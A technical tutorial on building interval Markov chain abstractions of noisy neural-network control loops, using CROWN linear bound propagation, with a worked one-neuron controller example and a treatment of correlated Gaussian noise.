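# Interval Markov chain abstractions of neural control loops built with bound propagation

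## Neural control loops with random disturbances

A neural control loop is a feedback system that contains a neural network. Often the network is the controller, which maps the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, to a motor command at every time step. In other systems the network is a model of the machine itself, which engineers train on recorded motion when the physics is too complicated to write down. Gusts, uneven ground and imperfect sensors push the machine off its predicted course, and engineers represent these disturbances as random noise. With noise in the model, safety is a matter of probability, such as how likely the state is to stay inside a safe region for the next ten steps, or to reach a goal without first leaving that region.

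Interval Markov chain abstraction gives proven lower and upper bounds on the probability of success, for which there is no general formula. The method replaces the continuous loop with a Markov chain, a model that jumps at random between finitely many states, and lets each jump probability lie anywhere in an interval. Algorithms for such chains then compute the bounds, which also hold for the original loop.

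### The loop and its transition kernel

The state x is a vector of n real numbers, and one step of the loop is

x' = f(x) + v

where x' is the next state. The function f is the closed-loop map: it gives the next state before noise, with the controller already substituted into the plant (the machine under control). The term v is additive noise, a fresh random vector at each step, independent of the state and of earlier steps. The usual choice for v, and the one behind all the calculations below, is a Gaussian with mean zero.

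A network can enter f in two ways. In the first, the plant has known equations g(x, u), where u is the control input, and a network π computes u from x. Then f(x) = g(x, π(x)), which combines ordinary equations with network layers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on software that proves bounds on networks, defines the closed-loop map this way. In the second, f is itself a network, which *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) calls a neural network dynamic model. It may describe the plant alone or the plant together with its controller, and if the controller is also a network, the two form one larger network. The mathematics is the same in both cases because f is a fixed, known function. The meaning of the result differs, because a safety bound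 computed with a plant model learned from data applies to the learned model.

The transition kernel T(X | x) is the probability that the next state lies in the set X when the present state is x. With Gaussian noise it is the share of a bell curve centred at f(x) that falls inside X. In one dimension, with standard deviation σ and X = [a, b],

T([a, b] | x) = Φ((b − f(x))/σ) − Φ((a − f(x))/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The present state x enters this formula only through f(x). Anyone who knows where f(x) can lie therefore knows everything about the network that the probabilities depend on, and the whole method rests on that fact.

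### A loop small enough to compute by hand

One small loop will serve as the example throughout. The plant is x' = x + u + v with a single state variable. The controller is a network with one neuron,

u = 0.5 − ReLU(x + 0.5)

where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The noise has standard deviation 0.2 and the safe set is [−1, 1].

Substituting the controller into the plant gives f(x) = (x + 0.5) − ReLU(x + 0.5). For any number z, z − ReLU(z) equals 0 when z is positive and z when it is not, which is to say min(z, 0). So

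f(x) = min(x + 0.5, 0)

When the state x is above −0.5, the controller outputs exactly −x, which sends the state to 0, up to noise. Below −0.5 its output saturates at 0.5, so a state at −1 reaches only −0.5, making the left end of the safe set the most vulnerable.

From any x between −0.5 and 1, the next state has mean 0, which is five standard deviations from either boundary of the safe set, so the probability of leaving the set in one step is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. From x = −1, the mean is −0.5, which is 2.5 standard deviations from the boundary at −1, so the probability rises to about 0.0062.

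### Safety and reach-avoid probability

Over a horizon of N steps, the safety probability from x is the probability that a state starting at x stays in the safe set S at every step from 0 to N. For a goal set G inside S, the reach-avoid probability is the probability that the state enters G by step N without first leaving S. Badings, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions*, give the example of a drone that must, with probability at least 0.9, reach a target within two minutes without hitting an obstacle. Adams and colleagues also treat richer tasks, such as visiting two regions in either order while avoiding a third, which they write in a temporal logic (a formal language for statements about sequences of events).

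Both probabilities obey a backward recursion. For safety, let Vₖ(x) be the probability of k further safe steps from x. Then V₀(x) = 1 for x in S, and

Vₖ₊₁(x) = ∫ Vₖ(y) T(dy | x), with the integral over S

while every Vₖ is 0 outside S. In words: average the probability of k safe steps over all the places where the next step may land. For reach-avoid the recursion keeps V at 1 on the goal and starts from 0 everywhere else.

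In the example, V₁(−1) is 0.9938. A second step lowers the probability only to about 0.9937, because the first step usually moves the state close to −0.5, where the controller works well. The horizon has to be finite for the probability to be informative, because Gaussian noise is unbounded. Every step from every state therefore has some chance of exit, here at least 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, and the probability of staying safe forever is zero.

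The recursion is exact, but no computer can run it directly, because each Vₖ is a function on a continuum of states and, for a network of realistic size, has no closed form after the first step or two. A finite approximation has to replace Vₖ, and a safety claim requires a proven bound on the approximation's error.

### What simulation leaves open

An engineer can instead estimate the failure probability by simulation, for example by running the loop 10,000 times from one starting state with random noise and counting the failures. If there are none, the failure probability from that state is below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence.

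That statement applies to only one starting state. In the example, 10,000 single steps from x = 0 would almost certainly show no exit, because the exit probability there is about one in 1.7 million. From x = −1 it is one in 161. Testing more starting points helps, but a region contains uncountably many, and any claim about the points between samples needs a bound on how f behaves there. Random starting states give an average over the region, which can be low even if exits are much more likely in a small part of it. Li and colleagues note that empirical testing alone cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical controllers require.

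For the abstraction method, Adams and colleagues prove that, for every initial state in the safe set, the true probability of satisfying the specification lies between the two bounds the algorithm computes for the cell (a region in a partition of the state space) containing that state. These bounds have no confidence level because the noise distribution is part of the model and the method computes probabilities by integration, without sampling.

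When the noise distribution is unknown, Badings and colleagues estimate intervals of transition probability from samples of the noise. Their guarantees hold with a confidence that the user chooses in advance. For a drone with six state variables flying in turbulence, they built two finite models with the same states and actions, one with intervals and one with a single estimated probability for each transition. They computed the best controller for each model and ran it 10,000 times in simulation. The model with single estimates predicted a much higher chance of reaching the goal than its controller achieved, while the lower bounds from the interval model held. A likely reason is that optimising over point estimates tends to select actions whose estimates happen to be too high.

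### Interval Markov chains

A finite Markov chain has one transition probability for each ordered pair of states. An interval Markov chain instead has a lower and an upper bound on each of these probabilities. For the transitions out of each state, the lower bounds must sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, so that at least one probability distribution fits between them.

The example can be illustrated with three states. Cutting its safe set at 0 gives a left cell [−1, 0] and a right cell [0, 1], and a third state represents everything outside. Throughout the right cell f(x) = 0, so the transition probabilities are the same from every point: 0.5 to the left cell, 0.5 to the right cell and 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ to the outside state. In the left cell, the probabilities depend on x, because the mean of the next state is −0.5 at x = −1 and 0 from x = −0.5 upward. The probability of staying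 in the left cell ranges from 0.5 to 0.9876, that of moving to the right cell from 0.0062 to 0.5, and that of leaving the safe set from 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.0062. The outside state is absorbing, meaning that it leads back to itself with probability 1, because a trajectory that has left the safe set has already failed.

The ranges come from grouping states into cells, not from ignorance about the loop. Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues (2019) explain in *Efficiency through Uncertainty* that a cell contains uncountably many starting points, each with its own transition probabilities, and that the finite model keeps only the minimum and maximum of these probabilities.

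The ambiguity set of a state contains every distribution that respects the intervals from that state. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) calls an abstraction sound when, for every point of every safe cell, the loop's true distribution over cells belongs to the ambiguity set of that cell. The set may also contain distributions that no point of the cell produces. For example, the intervals from the left cell allow the distribution 0.7 left, 0.2938 right and 0.0062 outside. No point of the cell produces it, because an exit probability of 0.0062 occurs only at x = −1, where the probability of staying left is 0.9876. Such extra distributions widen the final bounds but cannot make them wrong.

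*Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta, 2015) describes two ways to interpret the intervals. Either one unknown Markov chain fits the intervals and stays fixed, or an imagined adversary picks a new distribution from the ambiguity set at every visit to a state. The paper adopts the second interpretation, which suits a partition into cells because the loop can return to the left cell at −0.9 on one visit and at −0.1 on the next, with different transition probabilities each time.

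An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) adds a choice of action to an interval Markov chain, with separate intervals for each action. An IMDP with a single action is an interval Markov chain. Suppose the engineer in the example could also switch the controller off and set u = 0. The right cell would then have a second row of intervals. This row would be worse than the first, because from x = 1 the next state has mean 1, so the probability of leaving the safe set can be as high as 0.5. At each step a strategy picks the action, the adversary picks a distribution within that action's intervals, and the next state is drawn from that distribution. In the models of Adams and colleagues, the actions typically switch between feedback controllers, and an experiment with a car used seven of them.

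### The steps in order

The intervals above came from inspecting f directly, which is feasible for one neuron but not for several hundred. For networks of realistic size, the method works as follows.

1. Divide the safe set into cells and add the outside state.
2. Over each cell, compute a linear relaxation of the network, a pair of linear functions that lie below and above it everywhere on the cell.
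3. From the two linear functions, derive a mean box, an axis-aligned box that contains f(x) for every x in the cell.
4. For each pair of cells, find the smallest and the largest probability that a Gaussian with its mean in the box assigns to the target cell. These are the ends of the interval.
5. Model check the resulting chain or IMDP, that is, compute for each cell a lower and an upper bound on the probability of satisfying the specification.
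6. Where the two bounds lie too far apart, split cells and repeat.

Only the linear relaxation deals with the network's layers. Once the mean box is computed, the remaining steps don't use the network and would be the same for any other nonlinear f.

### Where the method came from

The finite model predates its use on neural networks. In *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, Givan, Leach and Dean (2000) introduced decision processes with intervals in place of exact probabilities and rewards. One intended use was aggregation. When a planner groups many states into one, their transition probabilities differ, and an interval can cover the variation. A partition cell groups infinitely many states in the same way. The paper's algorithms computed discounted reward, which gives later rewards less weight. The probability of reaching a set requires an undiscounted sum, for which the original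 convergence proof fails. In *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) proved convergence for that case.

Early abstractions of continuous systems mostly used ordinary Markov chains. Lahijanian and colleagues recount that some researchers estimated the transition probabilities by Monte Carlo simulation, while others bounded the error separately, using a limit on how fast the kernel changes with x. The second approach was rigorous but conservative, and generally used more cells than the accuracy required. Lahijanian and colleagues instead included the error in the model by using the kernel's minimum and maximum over each cell as the ends of an interval. They could then classify each cell by whether its states definitely, possibly or never satisfy the specification. Cauchi and colleagues computed these intervals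 for linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, where convex optimisation finds both ends exactly.

Linearity matters there because the image of a polytope (a region with flat faces) under a linear map is also a polytope, which a computer can describe by its corners. A neural network maps the cell to a shape with no such description. Adams and colleagues addressed this problem with linear relaxations, which network verification researchers had developed to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a network's output too much. They applied this method to systems with two to five state variables and networks of up to five hidden layers.

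In *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025), Gracia and Lahijanian generalised the finite model to allow probabilities for overlapping clusters of cells, which gives tighter bounds than intervals alone. Their 2026 paper shows that when interval models of general nonlinear systems are built from one-step reachable sets, their bounds are not guaranteed to converge to the true probability as the cells shrink.

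## Dividing the state space into cells

A good partition of the safe set gives every point in a cell the same role in the specification (goal, obstacle or neither) and makes the probability of landing in a cell easy to compute. A grid of boxes can do both when the noise components are independent, but when the components are correlated, the two aims conflict.

### The grid and the outside state

The safe set S must be bounded because finitely many bounded cells cannot cover an unbounded set. In the car experiment of Adams and colleagues, S contains positions from 0 to 10 in one direction and 0 to 2 in the other, with headings from −0.5 to 0.5. The simplest partition divides each axis into equal pieces, so every cell is a box. With k pieces per axis and n state variables, there are kⁿ cells. Cells can also differ in size. Neighbouring cells share a face, but this causes no problem because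 under Gaussian noise the next state lands exactly on a face with probability zero.

In the running example, five cells of width 0.4 cover the safe set [−1, 1].

| Cell | Interval | f(x) on the cell | Range of f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, −0.6] | x + 0.5 | −0.5 to −0.1 |
| 2 | [−0.6, −0.2] | min(x + 0.5, 0) | −0.1 to 0 |
| 3 | [−0.2, 0.2] | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | [0.2, 0.6] | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | [0.6, 1] | 0 | 0 |

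The network's one neuron switches on at −0.5, creating a kink inside cell 2. The network is linear on the other four cells. Moving a cut to −0.5 would put the kink on a cell boundary, but a network with hundreds of neurons has far too many kinks for a grid's cuts to line up with all of them.

An absorbing outside state records failure and removes the need to analyse f outside S. That region is unbounded, and f may take almost any value on it. Without absorption, a sound interval for the probability of returning to a given cell could therefore be close to [0, 1], and the adversary used to compute the upper bound could send failed trajectories directly to the goal. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2025) uses one absorbing state per axis, because its model stores the transition probabilities of each axis separately,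 and counts all of these states as failures.

Some tasks, such as flying a drone to a target in open air, have no natural boundary, so the engineer has to choose S. The lower bound is valid for the original task whatever the choice, because the model counts every trajectory that leaves S as a failure, even one that would have come back and succeeded. The upper bound applies only to the stricter task of succeeding without leaving S.

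### Labelling goals and obstacles

Each cell becomes a single state, so the finite model has to label the whole cell as either goal or not goal. If the edge of the goal runs through a cell, either label is wrong for some of its points, so it is best to draw cells that no such edge crosses. In *Strategy Synthesis for Partially-known Switched Stochastic Systems*, Jackson, Frew and colleagues (2021) first make the regions of interest disjoint, then partition each region and finally the remaining space. Lahijanian and colleagues define the faces of the cells with the same linear inequalities that define the regions in the specification.

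Where the cells cannot follow the regions, Cauchi and colleagues label them twice.

- For the lower bound, a cell counts as goal only if it lies wholly inside the goal, and as free of an obstacle only if it lies wholly outside the obstacle. Any path that succeeds in the finite model then also succeeds in the loop.
- For the upper bound, a cell counts as goal if any of its points is in the goal, and as free if any of its points is free. Any path that succeeds in the loop then also succeeds in the finite model.

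A cell on the edge of an obstacle counts as an obstacle in the first calculation and as free space in the second. Both calculations use the same transition intervals, so the second requires only one more run of the model checker.

Suppose the example had the goal [−0.1, 0.1], in the middle of cell 3. From x = 0.15 the next state has mean 0 and lands in the goal with probability 0.383. Under the first labelling no cell is a goal cell, so the computed probability of reaching the goal is 0 from every state. This is a valid lower bound but not a valid upper bound. Under the second labelling all of cell 3 is goal, so the upper bound there is 1. Both bounds are correct, but together they allow any probability from 0 to 1. Adding cuts at −0.1 and 0.1 would fix this by giving the goal its own cell.

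Mathiesen and colleagues use only the first labelling, in which goal cells must lie inside the goal and any cell that touches an obstacle is an obstacle cell. This is enough for a lower bound with any grid, but an upper bound also requires the grid to be aligned with the regions.

### The soundness condition

Let the cells be q₁ to qₘ, and take any point x in cell qᵢ. The kernel assigns a probability to each cell, and whatever remains belongs to the outside state. The point x therefore has its own distribution γₓ over the states of the finite model:

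γₓ(qⱼ) = T(qⱼ | x) for each cell qⱼ

γₓ(outside) = 1 − [T(q₁ | x) + … + T(qₘ | x)]

Write Γᵢ for the ambiguity set of cell qᵢ. In these symbols, the abstraction is sound if

γₓ ∈ Γᵢ for every cell qᵢ and every x in qᵢ

and if the outside state's ambiguity set contains only the distribution that stays outside with probability 1. Gracia and Lahijanian state the condition in this form for models with actions, where it must hold for every action as well.

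The transition bounds must hold for every x in a cell. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) describes a construction that needs less computation because it uses one representative point per cell and does not optimise over x. It produces an ordinary Markov chain. In the example, the loop leaves the safe set with probability 0.00023 from the centre of cell 1, at −0.8. From −1, in the same cell, the probability is 0.0062, about 27 times as high. A chain built from centres would therefore understate the risk from states near −1, and a safety claim based on it would need a separate bound on the error.

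Intervals avoid this by covering all the points at once. For each pair of cells, let

pᵢⱼ = the minimum of T(qⱼ | x) over all x in qᵢ

Pᵢⱼ = the maximum of T(qⱼ | x) over all x in qᵢ

and let Γᵢ contain every distribution that gives each qⱼ a probability between pᵢⱼ and Pᵢⱼ. If the cells fill S exactly, the interval for the outside state runs from 1 − max T(S | x) to 1 − min T(S | x), again over x in qᵢ. (The preprint of Adams and colleagues has the outside state where S belongs in this formula, evidently a misprint, since the result would be the probability of staying inside.)

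To prove soundness, fix a point x in qᵢ. T(qⱼ | x) is one of the values over which the minimum and maximum are taken, so it lies between them, and the same holds for the outside state. The cells and the outside state cover the whole space, so these probabilities sum to 1. Hence γₓ is a distribution that respects every interval, so it belongs to Γᵢ. It follows that the lower ends sum to at most 1 and the upper ends to at least 1, so Γᵢ is never empty.

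Three points of cell 1 show how much the distributions differ within a cell:

| Start x | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3023 | 0.6247 | 0.0666 | 0.0002 | < 0.0001 | 0.0062 |
| −0.9 | 0.1573 | 0.6827 | 0.1573 | 0.0013 | < 0.0001 | 0.0013 |
| −0.6 | 0.0062 | 0.3023 | 0.6247 | 0.0666 | 0.0002 | < 0.0001 |

The transition probability from cell 1 to cell 2 lies in [0.3023, 0.6827]. It is highest at x = −0.9, where the mean of the next state is −0.4, the centre of cell 2. Checking only the two ends of cell 1 would give a maximum of 0.6247, which would exclude the true distribution at x = −0.9 and make the model unsound.

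An interval that is too wide causes no such failure, so Adams and colleagues require only that the lower end be at or below the minimum and the upper end at or above the maximum. The method needs this looser requirement because computing the exact set of values that a large network takes on a cell is intractable.

### Correlated noise

If the noise components are independent, the probability of landing in a box is the product of one-dimensional probabilities, one per axis, each a difference of two values of Φ. Correlation destroys the product. A system with two modes from the experiments of Cauchi and colleagues provides a realistic case. If the noise sources that drive it are independent with unit variance, the noise on the state in the first mode has the covariance matrix

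C = [0.10 0.05; 0.05 0.05]

with a semicolon between the rows. The correlation between the two components is 0.71. Both are positive at once with probability 0.375, whereas multiplying the separate probabilities would give 0.25.

A change of coordinates restores the product. The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular directions along which the noise is uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance in its direction. Here they are

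- eigenvalue 0.1309, direction (0.851, 0.526), standard deviation 0.362
- eigenvalue 0.0191, direction (−0.526, 0.851), standard deviation 0.138

Let E be the matrix with the eigenvectors as columns and Λ the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, so that C = EΛEᵀ. The transformation, known as whitening, is

W = Λ^(−1/2) Eᵀ = [2.351 1.453; −3.804 6.155]

Multiplying by Eᵀ turns the axes to the eigenvectors, and multiplying by Λ^(−1/2) divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation. In the coordinates z = Wx the noise is Wv, with covariance WCWᵀ. Substituting for W and C gives the identity matrix, so the new components have variance 1 and no correlation. For the first component the arithmetic is

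2.351² × 0.10 + 2 × 2.351 × 1.453 × 0.05 + 1.453² × 0.05 = 1.00

For Gaussian noise, zero correlation implies independence. If the engineer lays the grid in the z coordinates, a cell is a box with sides [aₗ, bₗ], and

T(cell | x) = the product over l of [Φ(bₗ − mₗ) − Φ(aₗ − mₗ)]

where m = W f(x) is the mean of the next state in the new coordinates. Cauchi and colleagues introduced this grid for linear systems, and Adams and colleagues carried it over to networks. The function to bound is then W f(W⁻¹z), which amounts to one more linear layer at each end of f. In the one-dimensional example W is simply 1/0.2 = 5, so each cell is two standard deviations wide. The transformation requires every eigenvalue to be positive. It doesn't exist, for instance, when noise disturbs a vehicle's velocity but its position follows from the previous state exactly.

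The drawback is that regions with sides parallel to the original axes no longer line up with the cells. In the original coordinates, a cell with sides of length 1 in z is a 0.362 by 0.138 rectangle tilted by about 32 degrees. The safe set in this case study is the square from −2 to 2 on both axes. In the z coordinates, it becomes a parallelogram with angles of 45 and 135 degrees, which no grid of boxes can fill exactly.

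If the engineer keeps only the cells that lie wholly inside the square, the model treats the thin strips left along its edges as outside. Gracia and Lahijanian's definition of a valid partition permits this. The cells must stay within the safe set, and the failure state must contain everything unsafe but may contain more. The lower bound remains valid but falls, since some safe states now count as failures. The probability of staying in S is also no longer a plain sum over cells. Cauchi and colleagues bound it from below with a set of cells that fits inside S and from above with a set that covers S.

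The same happens at the edges of goals and obstacles. The task in the case study was to reach a green region without entering a red one, and in the first mode the labelling for the lower bound enlarged the red region and shrank the green one. Smaller cells reduce the loss, and the grid used cells as small as 0.05 across in and around these regions, compared with 0.13 elsewhere. The second mode has its own grid. The noise components in that mode are uncorrelated, so whitening only stretches the axes, and the cells' sides stay parallel to those of the regions.

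Much of the later work avoids the conflict by assuming uncorrelated noise. Adams and colleagues use diagonal covariance matrices in all three of their experiments. Mathiesen and colleagues also assume diagonal covariances, but they allow the noise to be a mixture of several Gaussians and point out that such mixtures can approximate any distribution arbitrarily well. An engineer could therefore replace correlated noise with a mixture and keep the original axes. But a finite mixture would only approximate the correlated Gaussian, so the bounds would hold for the mixture, and extending them to the real noise would require a proven limit on the difference between the two.

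## Bounding the network over one cell

The transition probabilities depend on x only through f(x), so the first step for each cell is to bound f over it. CROWN, a 2018 algorithm, computes a linear relaxation of the network over the cell, and simple arithmetic turns the relaxation into a mean box.

### Bounds on each neuron's input

A feedforward network alternates linear layers with an activation function σ. Layer k takes the output hₖ₋₁ of the layer before it and computes

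sₖ = Aₖhₖ₋₁ + cₖ and hₖ = σ(sₖ)

starting from h₀ = x. The matrix Aₖ holds the weights, the vector cₖ holds the biases, and σ acts on each entry separately. A last linear layer without an activation produces the output. Only σ is nonlinear, so only σ needs approximating. How well a straight line fits σ depends on how far a neuron's input can vary, so CROWN needs an interval [L, U] for the input of every neuron before it can draw any lines.

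Interval propagation finds these intervals with the least computation. It pushes the cell's box forward through the network and adds up the worst case of every incoming term, as if the terms could vary independently. Suppose two neurons in the first layer compute ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x + 0.7), and a neuron in the second layer receives their difference. On cell 2 of the example, [−0.6, −0.2], the two outputs lie in [0.4, 0.8] and [0.1, 0.5]. Subtracting the intervals gives [−0.1, 0.7], so the second-layer neuron might be on or off. But both outputs rise with x at the same rate, so their difference is always 0.3, and the neuron is always on and needs no approximation.

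Running CROWN itself on the part of the network that ends at that neuron gives the exact value, 0.3. Li and colleagues call this recursion the simplest and tightest way to get the intervals. The recursion ends at the first layer, because the cell directly bounds that layer's inputs.

### Two lines around each neuron

A ReLU neuron whose input s lies in [L, U] falls into one of three cases.

- If U ≤ 0, the neuron is off and its output is exactly 0.
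- If L ≥ 0, the neuron is on and its output is exactly s.
- If L < 0 < U, the neuron may be on or off, and αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ U(s − L)/(U − L).

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid. A common default is α = 1 when U is larger than −L and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lines.

In the example the neuron's input is s = x + 0.5, which runs from −0.1 to 0.3 on cell 2. The neuron may therefore be on or off, and the lines are

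αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ 0.75(s + 0.1)

The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at s = 0, where it is 0.075 too high.

The tanh and sigmoid functions are S-shaped, curving upward for negative inputs and downward for positive ones. Where L ≥ 0, the chord between the end points lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. Where U ≤ 0, the two swap roles. On an interval that contains 0 in its interior, the best upper line through the left end point touches the curve at some d > 0 that satisfies

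σ(d) − σ(L) = σ′(d)(d − L)

A few steps of bisection find d. If d is larger than U, the chord is already a valid upper line. The same method gives the lower line, starting from the right end point. Li and colleagues describe the corresponding construction for the sine, which has the same pattern of curvature between −π and π.

These lines fit closely on short intervals. For tanh on [0.5, 1], the chord and the tangent at the midpoint are about 0.024 apart. On [0.5, 0.75] they are about 0.006 apart, so halving the interval divides the gap by four.

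### Substituting backwards

CROWN starts from the output, which is an exact linear function of the last hidden layer, and rewrites it layer by layer until only x remains. Suppose it has already reached a lower bound of the form

output ≥ Λhₖ + d

Each entry of hₖ lies between two lines in sₖ. In matrix form, with one diagonal entry per neuron, the lower lines are Dₗsₖ + eₗ and the upper lines are Dᵤsₖ + eᵤ. A neuron with a positive coefficient in Λ pulls the output down when its own value is low, so a lower bound on the output needs the neuron's lower line. A neuron with a negative coefficient needs its upper line. Splitting Λ into its positive part Λ⁺ and its negative part Λ⁻ gives

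Λ′ = Λ⁺Dₗ + Λ⁻Dᵤ

d′ = d + Λ⁺eₗ + Λ⁻eᵤ

Substituting sₖ = Aₖhₖ₋₁ + cₖ is exact and turns the bound into Λ′Aₖhₖ₋₁ + d′ + Λ′cₖ, which has the same form as before but refers to the previous layer. Upper bounds use the same formulas with the two lines exchanged. Each substitution either preserves the bound or loosens it, so the final linear function is a valid bound throughout the cell.

The controller in the example has only one neuron and needs one substitution. Its output is u = 0.5 − ReLU(s), and the coefficient of the neuron is −1. The lower bound on u therefore takes the neuron's upper line:

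u ≥ 0.5 − 0.75(x + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.05 − 0.75x

The upper bound takes the neuron's lower line:

u ≤ 0.5 − α(x + 0.5)

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, explain why propagating linear bounds backward from the output often gives much tighter bounds than propagating them forward from the input, with moderately more computation. A forward pass has to fix each neuron's approximation without reference to the later layers, and the errors accumulate. A backward pass already has the coefficient with which each neuron affects the output.

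### From linear functions to the mean box

The smallest value of a linear function on a box lies at a corner, and the signs of the coefficients identify the corner. If the cell runs from x_low to x_high in each coordinate, the minimum of a·x + b is

a⁺·x_low + a⁻·x_high + b

and exchanging x_low and x_high gives the maximum. Applying the formula to the lower and upper function of each coordinate of f produces the mean box, one side per coordinate.

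Adams and colleagues derive the same box from a tighter shape. At each of the cell's 2ⁿ corners, the two linear functions define a small box, and the convex hull of these small boxes contains f(x) for every x in the cell. The mean box is the smallest axis-aligned box around the hull. It can be much larger than the hull when the coordinates of f vary together. For f(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂) on the unit square, the hull is the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2), while the mean box is the whole square [0, 2] × [0, 2]. Adams and colleagues still use the mean box for most transitions because computing the probability bounds from it takes less computation.

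The computational complexity of CROWN is O(k²N³) for k layers of N neurons, according to *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023). To bound the inputs of one layer, CROWN makes a backward pass through all the layers before it. Each step of that pass multiplies two N × N matrices, which takes N³ multiplications, and the number of steps over all the passes grows as k². For five layers of 100 neurons, the largest networks that Adams and colleagues tested, this is 2.5 × 10⁷ multiplications per cell, up to a constant factor.

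Nearly all of that work goes into computing the intervals for the neurons' inputs. If interval propagation computes them instead, only one backward pass with n rows remains, which takes about knN² multiplications. With five state variables that is 2.5 × 10⁵, a hundredth as many as before, but the wider intervals for the neurons make the final lines looser.

### Better slopes and smaller pieces

Jafarpour and colleagues point out that interval propagation through the whole network is CROWN with every slope set to zero. It is the fastest method and generally gives the loosest bounds. Two other techniques tighten CROWN's bounds by using more computation.

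α-CROWN optimises the slope α for every ReLU that may be on or off. Every choice between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so an optimiser can improve the slopes by gradient steps and stop at any time without losing soundness. In the example, the largest value of 0.5 − α(x + 0.5) on cell 2 is 0.5 + 0.1α, so the best slope for the controller is α = 0, which gives u ≤ 0.5. Together with the lower bound, this puts u in [0.2, 0.5], the exact range of the controller on the cell.

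Branch and bound cuts the problem into pieces, bounds each piece, and keeps the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. Li and colleagues describe two rules for cutting the input box, which are to halve the longest side or to halve the side with the largest product of length and coefficient in the current linear bound, since that side contributes most to the spread. They usually prefer the second rule, though it doesn't always give the better result.

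A cell can also be split on a neuron, with one piece for s ≥ 0 and one for s ≤ 0. The ReLU is linear on each piece, but with several state variables the pieces are generally no longer boxes. α,β-CROWN uses multipliers, the β in its name, to include the extra constraint in the bound. In the example the two kinds of split coincide, because cutting cell 2 at x = −0.5 separates where the neuron is off from where it is on.

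Splitting the input suits control loops because they typically have a handful of state variables and hundreds of neurons. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) uses it for a related problem, bounding the probability that a network with random input produces an unsafe output. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, their program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

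Splits inside a cell can tighten the mean box without adding states to the finite model, because the program combines the bounds from the pieces and then discards the pieces. Splits cannot make the box smaller than the true range of f. On cell 1 of the example, CROWN gives the true range, [−0.5, −0.1], without any splits, so only a smaller cell would give a narrower box.

Verification normally requires a yes-or-no answer, and Boetius and colleagues class bound propagation alone as incomplete because it cannot always give one. Building the abstraction does not require such an answer. A loose mean box still gives a sound model, so the engineer can decide how much time to spend on each cell. Exact mixed-integer encodings also exist, but they scale poorly.

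The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues shows how current software implements these options. A user writes the loop in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and gives an input box. α,β-CROWN then returns numerical bounds and, on request, the linear functions. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. By default it keeps refining the bounds for up to 360 seconds. At that limit, running 15,000 cells one after another could take two months, which would be impractical for an abstraction. Setting the number of iterations to 1 switches off the splitting and returns the plain CROWN bound.

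### The controller alone or the whole loop

The example's plant adds the control u to the state x, so the mean of the next state is x + u. On cell 2, x lies in [−0.6, −0.2] and u in [0.2, 0.5]. Adding the two intervals bounds the mean within [−0.4, 0.3], but its true range is [−0.1, 0].

Both input intervals are exact, so a better network verifier would not help. The loss of precision comes from adding the intervals as if u did not depend on x. The lower end, −0.4, combines x = −0.6 with u = 0.2, but the controller outputs 0.5 at x = −0.6 and outputs 0.2 only at x = −0.2.

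Bounding the composed map keeps the dependence. CROWN now starts from the mean m = x + 0.5 − ReLU(x + 0.5) and carries the direct term x along with the network. Substituting the neuron's lines gives

m ≥ x + 0.05 − 0.75x = 0.25x + 0.05

m ≤ x + 0.5 − α(x + 0.5) = (1 − α)(x + 0.5)

The lower function has a minimum of −0.1 at x = −0.6. With α = 1, the upper function is 0 everywhere, so the mean box is [−0.1, 0], which is exact.

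The largest value of the upper function on the cell is 0.3(1 − α), so the best slope for the loop is α = 1, while the best slope for the controller alone was α = 0. An engineer who optimises the controller's bounds before adding the plant therefore gets the worst slope for the loop.

| Method on cell 2 | Bounds on the mean |
|---|---|
| Interval propagation through the whole loop | −0.4 to 0.3 |
| CROWN on the controller with α = 0, then interval addition | −0.4 to 0.3 |
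| CROWN on the composed map, α = 0 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| CROWN on the composed map, α = 1 | −0.1 to 0 |
| True range | −0.1 to 0 |

Composing the map tightens the bounds only if linear bounds extend through the addition of x and u. Interval propagation through the whole loop adds x and u as independent quantities, so it gives the same loose result as treating the parts separately.

Adding the intervals for x and u loses the most precision where the controller is most effective. In cells 3, 4 and 5, the true mean is 0, but adding intervals gives [−0.4, 0.4]. Feedback stabilises a plant by cancelling part of its motion, and interval addition loses this cancellation because it lets x and u vary independently. In cell 1, the network's output u is constant at 0.5, so it does not depend on x and both methods give [−0.5, −0.1].

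In the finite model, allowing a mean of −0.4 rather than −0.1 raises the worst one-step exit probability for cell 2 from about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.00135.

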